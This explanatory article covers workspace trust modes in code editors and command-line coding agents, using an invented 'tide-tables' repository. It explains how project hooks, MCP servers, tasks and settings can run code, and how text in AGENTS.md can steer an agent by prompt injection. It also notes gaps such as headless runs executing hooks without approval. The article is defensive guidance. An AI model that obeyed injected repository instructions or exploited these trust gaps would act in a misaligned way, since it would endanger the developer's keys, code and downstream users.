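# Workspace trust modes in code editors and what they teach about coding agents in untrusted repositories

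## What a repository can run or say when it is opened

A workspace trust mode is a code editor feature that disables some of the editor's functions until the user confirms that they trust a project folder. Microsoft added the best-known one, Workspace Trust, to Visual Studio Code (VS Code) in 2021. Some makers of coding agents have since added a similar check. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands to carry out a programming task. Both editors and agents need this check because a folder of source code contains files that can trigger actions in the program that opens it, and someone other than the user may have written those files.

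Programmers keep most projects in repositories, which are folders of files with a record of every change. The program Git usually maintains this record, and a site such as GitHub usually hosts the repository. Cloning a repository copies the folder and its history to the developer's machine and normally runs nothing that came with it. Opening it is a separate step, in which the developer points an editor or an agent at the folder. That program lists and indexes the files and looks for configuration in places with fixed names, such as a subfolder named `.vscode`. Whoever controls the repository writes these configuration files, called project settings, and everyone who clones the repository receives them.

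### Why an editor runs code from the folder

An editor that only displayed text could open almost anything safely, but VS Code also runs code from the open folder on the user's behalf. *Workspace Trust* (Dias, 2021), a post on the editor's blog, responds to users who had objected that VS Code was just an editor and describes the ways it runs such code.

Tasks and debuggers are obvious examples. A task is a command that the developer can start from a menu, typically to build or test the project. A debugger runs the project's program, often after a task has built it, and lets the developer pause it line by line. Dias notes that this build can include an extra step unrelated to building. Linters, which mark likely mistakes and departures from the team's style in source code, are a less obvious example. One small edit can be enough to make the editor load a linter from the project's own dependency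 folder instead of the copy the user installed.

Language servers are separate processes that supply completions, definitions and error marks for a programming language. For some languages, they have to run the project's build scripts to work out what the code means. Many of these tools come as extensions, which are add-on programs that the user installs. *Workspace Trust*, Visual Studio Code's current manual page for the feature, gives the example of the built-in PHP extension, which has a setting for the location of the PHP program that checks files. A repository that could change this setting could choose which program the extension runs. The page also treats the terminal as a risk, because a shell may load environment variables or a start-up script from the folder it starts in.

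Teams commit such configuration to the repository so that new contributors get a working build and the team's style rules without lengthy setup. Dias stresses that the tools in all of his examples work as designed, so there is often no defect for Microsoft to fix. A given task is harmful because of its author's intention, which the editor cannot detect.

### An invented repository

Suppose a developer wants to fix a small bug in *tide-tables*, an invented open-source program that prints a harbour's high and low tide times. The developer clones the repository, opens it in VS Code and starts Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Besides the source code, the repository contains five files that matter here, all harmless as they stand.

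| File | Contents | Written by | Program that reads it | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `.vscode/tasks.json` | A task that downloads fresh tide data | The maintainer | VS Code | When the folder opens |
| `.vscode/settings.json` | The location of the linter | The maintainer | The linter's extension in VS Code | When the extension starts checking code |
| `.claude/settings.json` | A hook that prints the age of the data | A contributor | Claude Code | When a session starts |
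| `.mcp.json` | An MCP server that looks up harbours | The same contributor | Claude Code, and VS Code for its own agents | When the agent connects its tools |
| `AGENTS.md` | Notes on building, testing and style | The maintainer | Any agent that supports the format | When a session starts |

An ordinary task runs only when the developer chooses it, but one option in its definition makes it an automatic task, which the editor runs when the folder opens. The tide download in *tide-tables* is an automatic task. According to Visual Studio Code's *Integrate with External Tools via Tasks*, the editor by default does not run automatic tasks until the user has allowed them for that workspace, which it asks about once, and it never runs them in an untrusted folder. The download therefore runs only if the user has both trusted the folder and allowed automatic tasks, and any other command in its place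 would need only the same two permissions.

The linter setting is easier to overlook because it contains only a path, not a command, but whoever writes the path chooses which program runs. In *tide-tables*, the path points to a copy of the linter inside the repository, so that all contributors check their code with the same version.

A hook is a shell command that a coding agent's configuration runs at a set event. Anthropic lists events that occur once per session, once per turn of the conversation, or every time a tool is used. A team might use hooks to check each edited file or to refuse a dangerous deletion. The hook in *tide-tables* runs at the start of the session, before the developer has typed anything. In an interactive session, Claude Code waits for the user to accept its trust prompt before it runs any hook from a settings file. In a headless run, which has no interactive user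 (on a build server, for example), Claude Code shows no prompt and treats the folder as trusted, so the contributor's hook would run even though nobody had approved the folder. Before a headless run on somebody else's repository, Anthropic advises reviewing the project's settings or turning hooks off.

MCP servers are separate programs that give an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol. Some run at a remote address, and others run locally. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) explains that the agent starts a local server as a process on the developer's own machine, and that the server's definition names the program to start. The harbour lookup in *tide-tables* is local, so its program is running as soon as the agent connects to it, even if the agent never looks up a harbour. Microsoft warns in Visual Studio Code's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* that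 MCP servers defined in a project can start without a further prompt once the user trusts the folder, and it recommends reading tasks, hooks and server commands first. Anthropic instead gives project MCP servers their own approval prompt, which some kinds of session skip.

The last of the five files, `AGENTS.md`, is an instruction file, a text file that an agent loads as guidance. The format has no required fields. On the AGENTS.md site, its maintainers describe it as a README for agents, containing the build steps and conventions that would clutter a page meant for human readers. They count more than 60,000 open-source projects that use it. Claude Code reads `AGENTS.md` by default when it finds no `CLAUDE.md`, Anthropic's own format, in or above the working folder. Subfolders may contain more instruction files, which Claude Code loads only when it opens something there, so some of the guidance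 can arrive well into a session.

Two people wrote these five files, and the developer may never have heard of either. The maintainer can also accept changes from anyone, and a later update brings those changes to the developer's copy. According to Anthropic's settings documentation for Claude Code, a value in the project's shared file overrides the same value in the user's personal file, although permission rules and hooks from the two files combine. Only the user's private overrides for that project, command-line options and an employer's managed settings override the shared file. Among the exceptions, Claude Code accepts a project's choice of folder for the agent's saved notes only after the user accepts the trust prompt. Anthropic's stated reason is that a cloned repository can supply the settings file.

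### Configuration that runs and text that persuades

The five files in *tide-tables* can do harm in two ways. The first is execution by configuration, in which a program reads a setting and runs the command or other program it names. The task, the linter path, the hook and the MCP server definition work this way. The second is influence by text, in which a language model reads text, here `AGENTS.md`, and chooses an action partly because of it.

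Some of these files can do harm without the model choosing to act. If the model never responded, the download would still run when the folder opened and the hook would still fire at the start of the session, but the instruction file would have no effect. Datadog Security Labs, the research group of a company that sells monitoring software, had noticed that developers were learning to look for malicious hooks. In August 2026, its researchers tested whether a repository could get the same result without one in Claude Code and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In both agents, a repository that the user had trusted could run code without a hook before the first prompt, with no response from the model and no approval of a shell command. The researchers list other places to look, including editor tasks, environment settings and ordinary executable files, and they doubt that any manual review can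 cover them all.

Text in a repository can also lead an agent to run code. The AGENTS.md maintainers say that an agent will try to run the test commands listed in the file and fix whatever fails. But the model first has to propose the command, and the agent's permission rules may then block it or ask the user to approve it. Text is also less reliable than configuration. According to Anthropic, its own product enforces settings whatever the model decides, while instruction files shape the model's behaviour without guaranteeing that it complies. An attacker's instruction in `AGENTS.md` may therefore fail, but so may a maintainer's instruction to stay away from private keys. Anthropic recommends using a hook to block actions that the agent must never take.

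An attack by the second route is usually called prompt injection. The agent reads text in a file or other material and wrongly follows it as an instruction. The text need not be in an instruction file. An agent working on *tide-tables* might open the README, a comment in the source code or a file of test data, and Visual Studio Code's manual treats any file that an agent can pull into its context as a possible carrier. An order to the agent is at least out of place there. Instruction files are harder to judge, because the agent is supposed to follow them. The same file could contain a line asking the agent to run the tests before each commit and a line, in the same form, asking it to send the test logs to an outside address. Whether the agent was wrong to follow the second line depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted, and neither can be determined from the wording alone.

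One component can open both routes. Starting the harbour server in *tide-tables* is execution by configuration, and every answer the server returns is text that the model reads. Microsoft cautions in its Visual Studio Code guidance that connecting a server does not establish that its results are safe. An editor can block the first route, for the settings it knows about, by not acting on them. But an agent whose job is to work on the files can hardly refuse to read the text, so a defence against the second route has to limit what the agent may do after reading.

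### Whose permissions the code has

An editor or agent normally starts programs under the user's account. The operating system grants access by account, regardless of who wrote the command. Anthropic warns that command hooks have the user's full permissions and can change, delete or read any file the user can. In Claude Code's manual mode, the file tools ask before they read or write outside the folder where the session began, but Anthropic notes that a shell command the user approves can still write anywhere the account can. A sandbox, which limits the files, processes and network addresses a program can reach, narrows this access if the user has set one up and it covers the program.

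A developer's account typically has access to many things worth stealing, such as keys for logging in to servers, tokens for GitHub and cloud providers, passwords in local configuration files, open browser sessions, and the source code of every other project on the disk, which may include an employer's. Ordinary file permissions do little to protect these. On Linux, Claude Code stores its access keys in a file that only the user's account can read, which keeps out other accounts but not a hook or linter running as that user. Dias adds that attackers can go further by using the stolen tokens or through the software the developer writes, so the victims may include people who never opened the repository.

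Anyone who works on a project ends up running its code, whether by installing the dependencies, building the program or running its tests. Dias concludes that contributing to a project inherently means trusting its authors. A trust mode deals with an earlier and narrower problem. A developer who has just cloned *tide-tables* may only want to read it, or may not have decided yet whether it is worth building, so opening the folder should not be enough to run its code.

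The editor cannot make that decision itself. According to Dias, the trust prompt is worded as it is because VS Code cannot tell whether code is malicious, where it came from or whether the user intends to contribute, while the user may well know the last two. Until the user answers, VS Code can keep the folder in Restricted Mode, which switches off or limits most of the functions described above, including agents. Datadog Security Labs advises developers to treat a yes like running the project's setup script. The prompt doesn't mention a script, and instead asks whether the user trusts the people who wrote the files in this folder. The developer in our example may know the maintainer of *tide-tables* by reputation but not know the contributor at all.

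## How Workspace Trust works in VS Code

When a developer opens *tide-tables* in VS Code for the first time, the editor opens the folder in Restricted Mode and shows a banner at the top of the window and a badge in the status bar. Until June 2026, the developer had to answer a trust dialog before looking at any file. Microsoft changed the default in that month's release so that people could browse the code before deciding, according to the release notes, *Visual Studio Code 1.126* (2026). Developers can bring the dialog back by changing one setting.

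The developer can now trust the folder in two ways. They can follow the banner to the Workspace Trust editor, a panel that lists the features Restricted Mode has disabled and has a Trust button. Or they can try something Restricted Mode blocks, such as opening a terminal, and VS Code will show the trust prompt. They can also leave the folder in Restricted Mode, which Microsoft recommends for anyone in doubt, since they can always trust it later.

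### What Restricted Mode limits

Users can read and edit text whether or not they trust the folder. In an untrusted folder, Restricted Mode disables or limits features that might run the folder's code. Visual Studio Code's manual lists six: agents, the terminal, tasks, debugging, some settings and many extensions. Microsoft claims only that the mode "tries to prevent" automatic execution.

VS Code turns agents off completely in an untrusted folder because of the risk of prompt injection. An agent that follows an instruction in one of the folder's files could edit code, run terminal commands or make web requests. The restriction also applies in the Agents window, a companion window for running and reviewing agent sessions across several projects. The main editor window and the Agents window share one trust state, which the user can change from either. If they kept separate records, an agent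 could work in the Agents window on a folder that was still in Restricted Mode in the editor. Trusting the folder allows agents to start but doesn't approve their actions. According to VS Code's security guidance, an agent's terminal commands still need the user's approval unless the user has turned on some form of automatic approval.

VS Code also blocks the terminal in Restricted Mode, because a shell may load files from the folder as it starts. If the user tries to open a terminal, the trust prompt appears, and if they cancel it, no terminal opens. A developer whose shell loads nothing from the folder can allow terminals in untrusted folders through a setting, which Microsoft announced in VS Code's *January 2026 (version 1.109)* (2026). The setting removes only the check on opening the terminal, so if the developer then runs the project's tests there, the project's code runs with the developer's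 full permissions.

Tasks, which come with the repository, get the same treatment. VS Code shows the trust prompt when the user tries to run a task or even just list the available tasks. Microsoft gives no separate reason for the prompt on listing, but building the list can involve interpreting project files. Workspace Tasks, an independent extension that collects tasks from Makefiles, package scripts and similar files, doesn't parse any of these files in an untrusted folder because they may contain arbitrary commands.

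Starting a debugging session also brings up the trust prompt, since the extension that provides the debugger may run a program to do so.

Restricted Mode disables only some project settings, which VS Code calls workspace settings. VS Code still applies harmless preferences, such as indent width, but ignores settings that Microsoft has tagged as needing trust, typically because they can contain the path to a program. A link in the Workspace Trust editor shows the user which of the project's settings are not being applied.

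VS Code disables extensions in Restricted Mode unless their authors have declared that the extensions can work there.

The terminal, tasks and debugging all bring up the same trust prompt, and the answer applies to the whole folder. A developer who agrees in order to open a terminal in *tide-tables* also enables the debugger, the agents, the ignored settings and the disabled extensions.

### What an extension declares

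Microsoft can decide for itself what the built-in features do in an untrusted folder, but other people write most extensions. VS Code's *Workspace Trust Extension Guide* asks each author to make a declaration in the extension's manifest, the file that describes the extension to the editor. There are three possible values:

| Declaration | In Restricted Mode | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The extension runs as usual | Extensions that need no trust for anything they do |
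| Unsupported | The extension stays off until the user trusts the folder | Extensions that cannot work without trust |
| Limited | The extension runs, with its risky features off | Extensions that need trust for only some features |

With either of the last two, the author must add a description of why the extension needs trust. Extensions that run no code, such as colour themes, need no declaration and work whether or not the workspace is trusted.

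Microsoft suggests questions about how an extension uses the folder to help developers decide whether it needs trust. If the extension never uses the folder's contents, it probably doesn't. It does if it treats any of those contents as code, for example by loading a module from the project's own dependency folder, where an attacker may have placed an altered copy. Settings can also be a risk, since a malicious project could gain some control over a command-line program if the extension passes a setting's value to it as an option. A setting that only determines which shell's documentation to show is probably harmless.

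For an extension with limited support, the developer can list the settings that a malicious project could abuse. In Restricted Mode, VS Code gives the extension only the user's own values for those settings, and the extension needs no further code to filter them. When the user trusts the folder, VS Code notifies the extension that its configuration has changed, and the project's values take effect.

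Extension authors need code to restrict features other than settings. An extension can check the boolean `isTrusted` property and listen for the event VS Code sends when the user grants trust, so the author can keep a risky function from running until then. Microsoft also asks authors to hide the corresponding menu items and buttons. A hidden command can still be called in other ways, so the author must also block it in code or wait to register it until the user trusts the folder.

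An extension that only supplies a debugger or a set of tasks can declare full support, even though those features are risky. VS Code itself prevents tasks and debugging in Restricted Mode, so the extension doesn't need its own check.

If an extension's author declares nothing about Workspace Trust, VS Code treats the extension as unsupported and disables it in untrusted folders. Microsoft describes this rule as the most security-conscious approach for the user. The rule also disables harmless extensions that are no longer maintained, so their icons and commands disappear from the window. A developer who installs a new extension in Restricted Mode can either trust the workspace or install the extension without granting trust. In the second case, VS Code disables or limits the extension if it doesn't fully support untrusted folders.

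In *tide-tables*, the linter extension's declaration determines what happens to the linter path in the project's settings. If the extension has no declaration, it stays off in Restricted Mode and the developer sees no linter warnings. If it declares limited support and lists the path as a restricted setting, it runs the linter the developer has configured and ignores the copy in the repository. But VS Code relies on the author's assessment, so if the author has declared full support without noticing the danger, the extension can receive the project's path and run the repository's copy in Restricted Mode.

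### How VS Code records trust

When the user trusts a folder, VS Code adds it to a list called Trusted Folders & Workspaces, which the user can inspect and edit in the Workspace Trust editor. VS Code asks whether the user trusts the people who wrote the files, but it stores the folder's location on disk, so the entry still applies after the contents change.

Trusting a folder also trusts all of its subfolders, so Microsoft suggests grouping repositories by folder. In its manual's example, a developer keeps familiar repositories in `TrustedRepos` and trusts that whole folder, but keeps unfamiliar ones in `ForEvaluation` and trusts them one at a time. Microsoft also suggests having one parent folder for each organisation whose code the developer uses, which fits its advice that repositories from well-known organisations on GitHub are usually safe to trust.

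With either layout, the developer decides whether to trust a repository when choosing where to clone it. If *tide-tables* goes into `TrustedRepos`, it opens with every feature available and no Restricted Mode banner. This is convenient if the developer has sorted the repositories carefully. But many people keep all their projects in one folder, and the technology site How-To Geek points out that trusting that folder trusts every repository in it, which undermines the feature.

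The Workspace Trust editor used to have a Trust Parent button beside the similar-looking Trust button. Microsoft removed the Trust Parent button in the June 2026 release because users could easily select it by accident and trust more than they intended. Users can still trust a parent folder by adding its path to the list of trusted folders.

Inherited trust is also harder to withdraw. The Workspace Trust editor has a Don't Trust button that returns a folder to Restricted Mode, but only if the folder has its own entry. If the folder inherits trust, the editor instead shows a note that the trust comes from another folder. A developer who doubts one repository in `TrustedRepos` has to move it elsewhere or stop trusting the whole parent folder.

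### Loose files, extra folders and empty windows

A list of trusted folders is not enough, because a window can also contain files from outside the workspace, multiple folders, or no folder.

When a developer has a trusted project open and opens a single file from outside it, VS Code offers to open the file in the same window or in a new one in Restricted Mode, which Microsoft calls the safest option. A setting can make VS Code always do one or the other without showing the dialog. A checkbox in the dialog saves the developer's choice as this setting for all workspaces, so a quick decision about one file can apply to every later one.

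VS Code can also show several folders in one window as a multi-root workspace. When the user adds a folder to a trusted multi-root workspace, VS Code asks whether they trust its files. If they say no, the entire workspace switches to Restricted Mode, including the folders they already trusted. A developer who wants to look at *tide-tables* while working on something else is therefore better off opening it in a separate window.

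An empty window, with no folder open, has no project settings to apply. It has full trust by default, and all installed extensions run in it. If the user opens a file there, VS Code prompts the user about it, because the file has no parent folder in the window from which to inherit trust. The user can put the empty window into Restricted Mode only for the current session, and has to change a setting to make every empty window start restricted.

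### Servers and hooks under the same decision

VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* describes four trust decisions, which concern the workspace, the publisher of an extension, an MCP server, and a network domain from which an agent wants to fetch content. An MCP server defined in the repository inherits the workspace's trust. A server from another source may need its own decision, and VS Code may prompt again when that server's configuration changes. According to VS Code's *MCP configuration reference*, the command for resetting trust in MCP servers clears only these separate decisions, not the trust that the repository's servers inherit. To withdraw trust from the harbour lookup in *tide-tables*, the developer therefore has to withdraw it from the folder.

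The documented behaviour used to be different. According to an earlier version of VS Code's guide to MCP servers, users who added a server to a workspace had to confirm that they trusted it before it first started, and a dialog linked to the server's configuration so they could review it.

Which hooks run depends on the agent the developer uses. VS Code can run agents through several programs that it calls harnesses, including ones from GitHub Copilot, Claude and Codex. Microsoft's *Configure agent hooks in Visual Studio Code* explains that the Copilot harness reads hooks from its own folder in the repository and also from the repository's `.claude/settings.json`. The contributor who added a Claude Code hook to *tide-tables* may therefore have added one to Copilot sessions as well. Microsoft cautions that sharing a file doesn't guarantee that a hook will work the same way in both. For example,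 according to GitHub's reference for Copilot hooks, hook output must be in a structured format, and Copilot treats anything else as no output. The hook in *tide-tables* prints a plain line of text, so under Copilot the command could run and the developer might never see the result.

Hooks that an employer's administrators install on a machine load whether or not the folder is trusted. This doesn't give a malicious repository a way to attack, because the hooks come from a protected location outside it. GitHub still advises administrators not to let these hooks run scripts from the workspace.

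### The example repository in both states

The table follows *tide-tables* from Restricted Mode to full trust, assuming default settings.

| Item | In Restricted Mode | After the user trusts the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Opens for reading and editing, possibly with fewer language features | Opens with all language features |
| `.vscode/tasks.json`, the tide download | Does not run | Runs when the folder opens, if the user has also allowed automatic tasks |
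| `.vscode/settings.json`, the linter path | VS Code ignores the path or disables the extension, unless the extension claims full support | The extension runs the copy of the linter in the repository |
| `.claude/settings.json`, the hook | Does not run in VS Code, because agents are off | Can run when a session starts in a harness that reads the file |
| `.mcp.json`, the harbour lookup | Does not start in VS Code | Can start without a separate trust prompt |
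| `AGENTS.md` | The developer can read it, but no agent in VS Code loads it | Agents that support the format load it as guidance |
| Terminal | VS Code shows the trust prompt | Opens normally |

Under Workspace Trust, only the tide download needs a second permission, not the linter path, the hook or the server definition. The user can change that permission later with a menu command described in master.dev's *Make VS Code Automatically Run Your Project Startup Commands*.

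The middle column applies only to programs that VS Code controls. If the developer leaves *tide-tables* in Restricted Mode but starts Claude Code from a separate terminal application, VS Code does not control what Claude Code does. Claude Code then relies on its own trust prompt and its record of the developer's answer. The same is true if the developer has allowed terminals in Restricted Mode and starts Claude Code in one.

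### Limits and built-in exceptions

Workspace Trust relies on extensions behaving as declared. Microsoft warns that Workspace Trust can't stop a malicious extension from running code and ignoring Restricted Mode. An extension can read any file on the machine and run programs, and nothing enforces its declaration that it will switch off a feature. Restricted Mode can stop a malicious project from misusing an extension that does behave as declared.

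Microsoft also uses checks against malicious extensions that don't depend on which folder is open. According to VS Code's *Extension runtime security*, several antivirus engines scan each new extension and each update before it appears in the Visual Studio Marketplace, Microsoft's catalogue of extensions. A check mark shows that a publisher has proved ownership of a web domain and has been in good standing on the Marketplace for at least six months. VS Code also asks the user to trust a publisher before it activates that publisher's extensions.

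Users can weaken the protection with a setting that overrides an extension's declaration. An extension whose author never considered Workspace Trust then runs in untrusted folders as though it fully supported them. Microsoft offers this for useful extensions that nobody maintains any more, but warns that an author may have had a good reason for keeping an extension out of Restricted Mode. Users can limit the override to one version of the extension. Otherwise, it also applies to later versions, which may do more with the project's files.

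Users can also turn Workspace Trust off. One setting disables it permanently, so that VS Code behaves as it did before version 1.57, which introduced the feature. The command-line switch `--disable-workspace-trust` disables it for a single session. The chip maker NXP has an extension that can manage programming projects automatically, but granting trust requires a person to click. In *Important notes and limitations of MCUXpresso Tasks automation framework*, NXP therefore instructs users to start VS Code with the switch. This avoids the interruption but also removes the check on the project's files.

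VS Code also grants trust automatically when the user connects to a GitHub Codespace, a development environment that GitHub hosts, or attaches the editor to a running Docker container, an isolated environment for software. Microsoft's reason is that users should already have a high level of trust in these managed environments. Microsoft documents a true value of `isTrusted` as meaning that the user has explicitly trusted the workspace, but extensions cannot tell whether the user was asked, because the property has only two values.

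Microsoft's reason is about the environment, but the trust prompt is about whether to trust the people who wrote the code. A developer who clones *tide-tables* inside a container and attaches VS Code to it knows no more about the contributor than before. The container may limit what the contributor's code can reach, but Microsoft notes in its guidance on development containers that their access to the host machine and the network depends on the folders they share, their permissions and their network configuration. If the container shares the developer's home folder, for instance, a malicious task could reach many of the same keys and projects as it could on the host.

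## Trust modes in other editors and in coding agents

Text editors let files change how the editor behaves long before Workspace Trust. Vim reads modelines, which are lines near the top or bottom of a file that set options such as the indent width. Modelines can set only some options, but in 2019 Vim's developers had to fix a flaw that let a modeline run commands, because Vim failed to block one command there. They then turned off expressions in modelines by default. Emacs has file-local variables, which can contain code as well as preferences. It applies values it lists as safe and asks the user about the rest, and the user can permanently mark a particular value as safe.

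Neovim and Emacs later added features that come closer to a trust mode. Neovim, an offshoot of Vim, can load a start-up file from the current project. It prompts the user first and stores a hash of the file's contents with the answer, so it prompts again if the file changes. Emacs 30, released in 2025, lets users list files and folders whose code the editor may run without prompting.

JetBrains, the maker of IntelliJ IDEA and PyCharm, added trusted projects in early 2021. Trust is particularly important in its editors because they run build files to work out a project's structure, and a build file for a tool such as Gradle is itself a program. The user can trust an unfamiliar project, preview it in Safe Mode or not open it. In Safe Mode, the user can browse the code, but the editor doesn't run build scripts or start-up tasks. As in VS Code, the user can trust a whole parent folder, and the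 editor keeps the trusted locations in its own settings.

### Zed's worktree trust

Zed, a newer code editor with its own support for AI agents, had no trust check until December 2025. Swanson (2025), in *Zed Moves Toward Secure-by-Default*, attributes the change to two vulnerability reports by Aaron Portnoy of the security company Mindgard. In both, a repository could use its project settings file, `.zed/settings.json`, to make Zed run any program with the user's permissions. Zed started a program listed as an MCP server as soon as the user opened the project, and one listed as a language server when the user opened a file in the matching language. Tenable's public records of the two flaws, *CVE-2025-68433* and *CVE-2025-68432* (2025), both list the new worktree trust mechanism as the fix.

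A worktree in Zed is any folder or single file that the user opens as a project, which is broader than Git's use of the word. Every new worktree starts in Restricted Mode, with an exclamation mark in the title bar that opens the trust prompt. In the first release, Restricted Mode stopped Zed from applying the project's settings file, downloading or starting the language servers configured there, and installing or starting the MCP servers.

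Zed's current manual adds the project's tasks and debugging configurations to the list. Zed also stops tasks that would run automatically, even if the user defined them for all projects. Since Zed reads `.vscode/tasks.json` as well as its own task file, the restriction covers the tide download task that the maintainer of *tide-tables* wrote for VS Code. The list does not include the terminal or Zed's own agent, whereas VS Code blocks both its terminal and its agent.

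Zed has also loosened one restriction. The first version, which Bulatov, Miller and colleagues added in *Introduce worktree trust mechanism*, held back all language servers and MCP servers, including those for the code formatter Prettier and for GitHub Copilot. According to the current manual, servers that Zed installs globally start as usual in any worktree. The repository didn't choose these programs and can't replace them through its settings file. The exemption is safe only if the programs don't run code from the folder themselves, and some linters do.

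Zed remembers whether the user trusted a worktree or chose to stay in Restricted Mode. If the user stayed in Restricted Mode, the prompt doesn't open automatically for that worktree again, but the title-bar icon still opens it. Each choice applies to one path on one connection. At launch, Swanson described trust as separate for each host, so trusting a local project wouldn't trust the same path on a remote server. According to Zed's current manual, trust is also separate for each port and user name used to connect to the same server.

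A checkbox in Zed's trust prompt extends trust to all projects in the parent folder, including future ones. Trusting a folder also makes Zed trust single files opened on the same host. Until the user trusts a folder there, each single file needs its own answer, even Zed's own settings file. Zed asks about single files because opening one may start a language server, which an attacker may have compromised. The prompt therefore protects against bad tools as well as bad projects, but a user looking at a harmless file has little evidence for judging the tool.

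To withdraw trust, the user can run a command that clears every saved answer and restarts Zed, which stops any servers still running. Users can also turn on a setting that trusts all worktrees. Swanson suggests it for people who work in a sandboxed virtual machine or only on their own code. Zed doesn't save the trust it grants under this setting, so the prompts come back if the user turns it off.

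### Theia and extensions that declare nothing

Theia IDE is an open-source editor that can run VS Code extensions, and its trust mode deliberately follows VS Code's. It shows a dialog the first time a user opens a folder, and closing it counts as declining to trust the folder. Tasks and debugging stay off in Restricted Mode. But Theia treats extensions quite differently from VS Code, according to its manual page of May 2026.

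In untrusted folders, VS Code disables extensions that declare nothing about Workspace Trust, but Theia loads them. Theia skips only extensions that explicitly declare they don't support untrusted folders. It also loads extensions with limited support as if they had full support, because its developers haven't implemented the intermediate case yet.

In *tide-tables*, if the linter extension's author never considered trust, the extension stays off in VS Code but runs in Theia, where it may use the path in the project's settings to start the repository's copy of the linter. If the author declared limited support and relied on VS Code to filter out that path, the declaration doesn't make Theia filter it. A check in the extension's own code may still help.

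VS Code's default gives developers a reason to trust a folder just to get their tools back. Theia's default avoids this but protects users only from extensions whose authors considered the danger and declared it. Authors who overlooked the danger are the least likely to have declared it, so VS Code's default is better for security.

Theia is more thorough with AI features. In an untrusted folder, it turns off the chat, inline completion and other AI commands, and doesn't automatically start MCP servers. It also ignores project settings that would change which tools need the user's confirmation, and doesn't load the project's prompt templates, which could add text to an agent's system message. It blocks external images in chat answers too, because loading an image sends a request to another server, and the image's address can include information from the conversation.

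According to its manual page, Theia has no separate page for reviewing trust, and some parts of the editor may still work as usual in an untrusted folder. The status bar shows the restrictions registered in the user's version.

### Command-line agents

A command-line agent can start in a folder that no editor has opened, so it needs its own trust check. Claude Code, Copilot CLI and Codex CLI show a trust prompt by default in interactive sessions, while Gemini CLI shows one only if the user has turned the feature on. The agents also behave differently when the user declines to trust the folder.

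**Claude Code** closes if the user refuses to trust the folder at the start, so there is no restricted session. Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* explains that Claude Code keeps trust decisions in `~/.claude.json`, a file it maintains in the user's home folder. Inside a Git repository, Claude Code attaches the decision to the repository's root, even if the session started in a subfolder. The decision doesn't extend to nested repositories, such as submodules. Outside a repository, it covers the starting folder and its subfolders, except for any repositories inside them.

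The trust prompt also affects permission rules. A project can supply rules that let the agent run certain commands without asking or give it access to more folders. Anthropic applies these rules only after the user accepts the prompt for that exact folder, and the prompt lists them for review. Rules that block a command or require the agent to ask first apply immediately, because they can only restrict the agent.

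Claude Code normally exempts the user's private settings for a project from the trust step. But a repository could include a file with the same name, so Claude Code checks whether Git tracks the file. If Git does, Claude Code treats the file as part of the repository and doesn't apply its rules until the user has granted trust. Running Git can itself execute code from a repository, so Claude Code runs this check only after the user has trusted the folder or a suitable parent folder. In a headless run, it runs the check without waiting for the user's answer.

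A user can also move a session to a new folder. Claude Code then asks about the folder, and in recent versions the prompt lists the hooks, allow rules and helper commands that the folder's settings would activate. If the user refuses, the session stays where it was.

**Gemini CLI**, Google's agent, has its own Restricted Mode, which Google's *Trusted Folders* calls "safe mode". The trust feature is off by default. Once the user enables it, Gemini CLI scans each new folder for commands, MCP servers, hooks, skills and settings that override the user's, and lists what it finds in the trust dialog. It also flags dangerous settings, such as one that turns off the agent's sandbox. The user can trust the folder, trust its parent or refuse, and Gemini CLI saves the answer in `~/.gemini/trustedFolders.json`.

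A user who declines to trust a folder can continue in safe mode, where Gemini CLI ignores the project's settings and its `.env` files, which usually contain passwords and other environment variables. It connects to no MCP servers and loads no custom commands, not even the user's own. It also asks before every tool call, whatever the user has chosen elsewhere. Zed, by contrast, still runs MCP servers that the user installed globally. Google's approach is less convenient in an untrusted folder, but it prevents text in that folder from reaching tools that the user connected for other work.

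Safe mode also seems to block instruction files. Google's manual mentions automatic memory loading only for directories named in local settings. But in a proposed change to the warning message, project collaborator galz10 (2026) listed `GEMINI.md`, Gemini CLI's instruction file, among the things the CLI does not apply in an untrusted folder.

**Copilot CLI**, GitHub's agent, asks at the start of a session whether the user trusts the files in the current folder and below. As GitHub explains, the user can say yes for that session only or for future sessions too. Saying no ends the session. Copilot CLI saves only the permanent approvals, in `~/.copilot/config.json`, where users can edit them. Repository hooks and the project's MCP servers don't run until the user trusts the folder. Session-only trust suits a developer who wants help with *tide-tables* once, without trusting later updates to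 it.

**Codex CLI** stores each project's trust setting in the user's own configuration file, `~/.codex/config.toml`. If the user marks a project as untrusted, Codex can still work there, but it skips the project's `.codex/` configuration, including hooks and rules, according to OpenAI's *Config basics*. The user's own settings and hooks still load. OpenAI's description of what Codex skips doesn't mention `AGENTS.md`, which normally sits outside the `.codex/` folder.

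Some settings never take effect from a repository, even one that the user has trusted, so these limits don't depend on the user answering a prompt correctly. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists keys that a project can't override, including those that choose the model provider, handle sign-in and determine where usage data is sent. A repository that could change the provider's address might send the user's conversations to an attacker's server. In Claude Code, a project can't start sessions in the mode that skips permission prompts, although versions before 2.1.257 allowed this.

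The agents differ most in headless runs, where nobody can answer a trust prompt. Gemini CLI stops with an error if its trust feature is on and the folder is untrusted, unless whoever set up the run told it to skip the check. Copilot CLI leaves repository hooks and project MCP servers off by default, according to NewReleases' *npm @github/copilot 1.0.40*, a copy of GitHub's release notes. Since version 1.0.49, however, it has loaded those servers if the user has already trusted the folder, according to NewReleases' *npm @github/copilot 1.0.49*.

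In a headless session, Claude Code skips the project's allow rules and some other content unless someone has trusted that exact folder, but it runs the repository's ordinary hooks either way, as the *tide-tables* example showed. An untrusted repository therefore can't use an allow rule to let the model run a command without asking, but it can run a command directly through a hook. Turning hooks off in the user's personal settings doesn't reliably prevent this, because the project's settings can turn them back on.

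### CoCo Desktop

Snowflake, a company that sells data storage and analysis, offers CoCo Desktop, an agent-centred editor built on VS Code. In a folder the user hasn't trusted, CoCo Desktop replaces the chat with a button for trusting the workspace. It also disables the agent's hooks, MCP servers, subagents, skills, prompt files and file access, along with the instructions in `AGENTS.md`, according to Snowflake's *Security*. Plain editing and the terminal still work, whereas VS Code blocks the terminal by default in untrusted folders. Snowflake describes this restricted mode as a preview.

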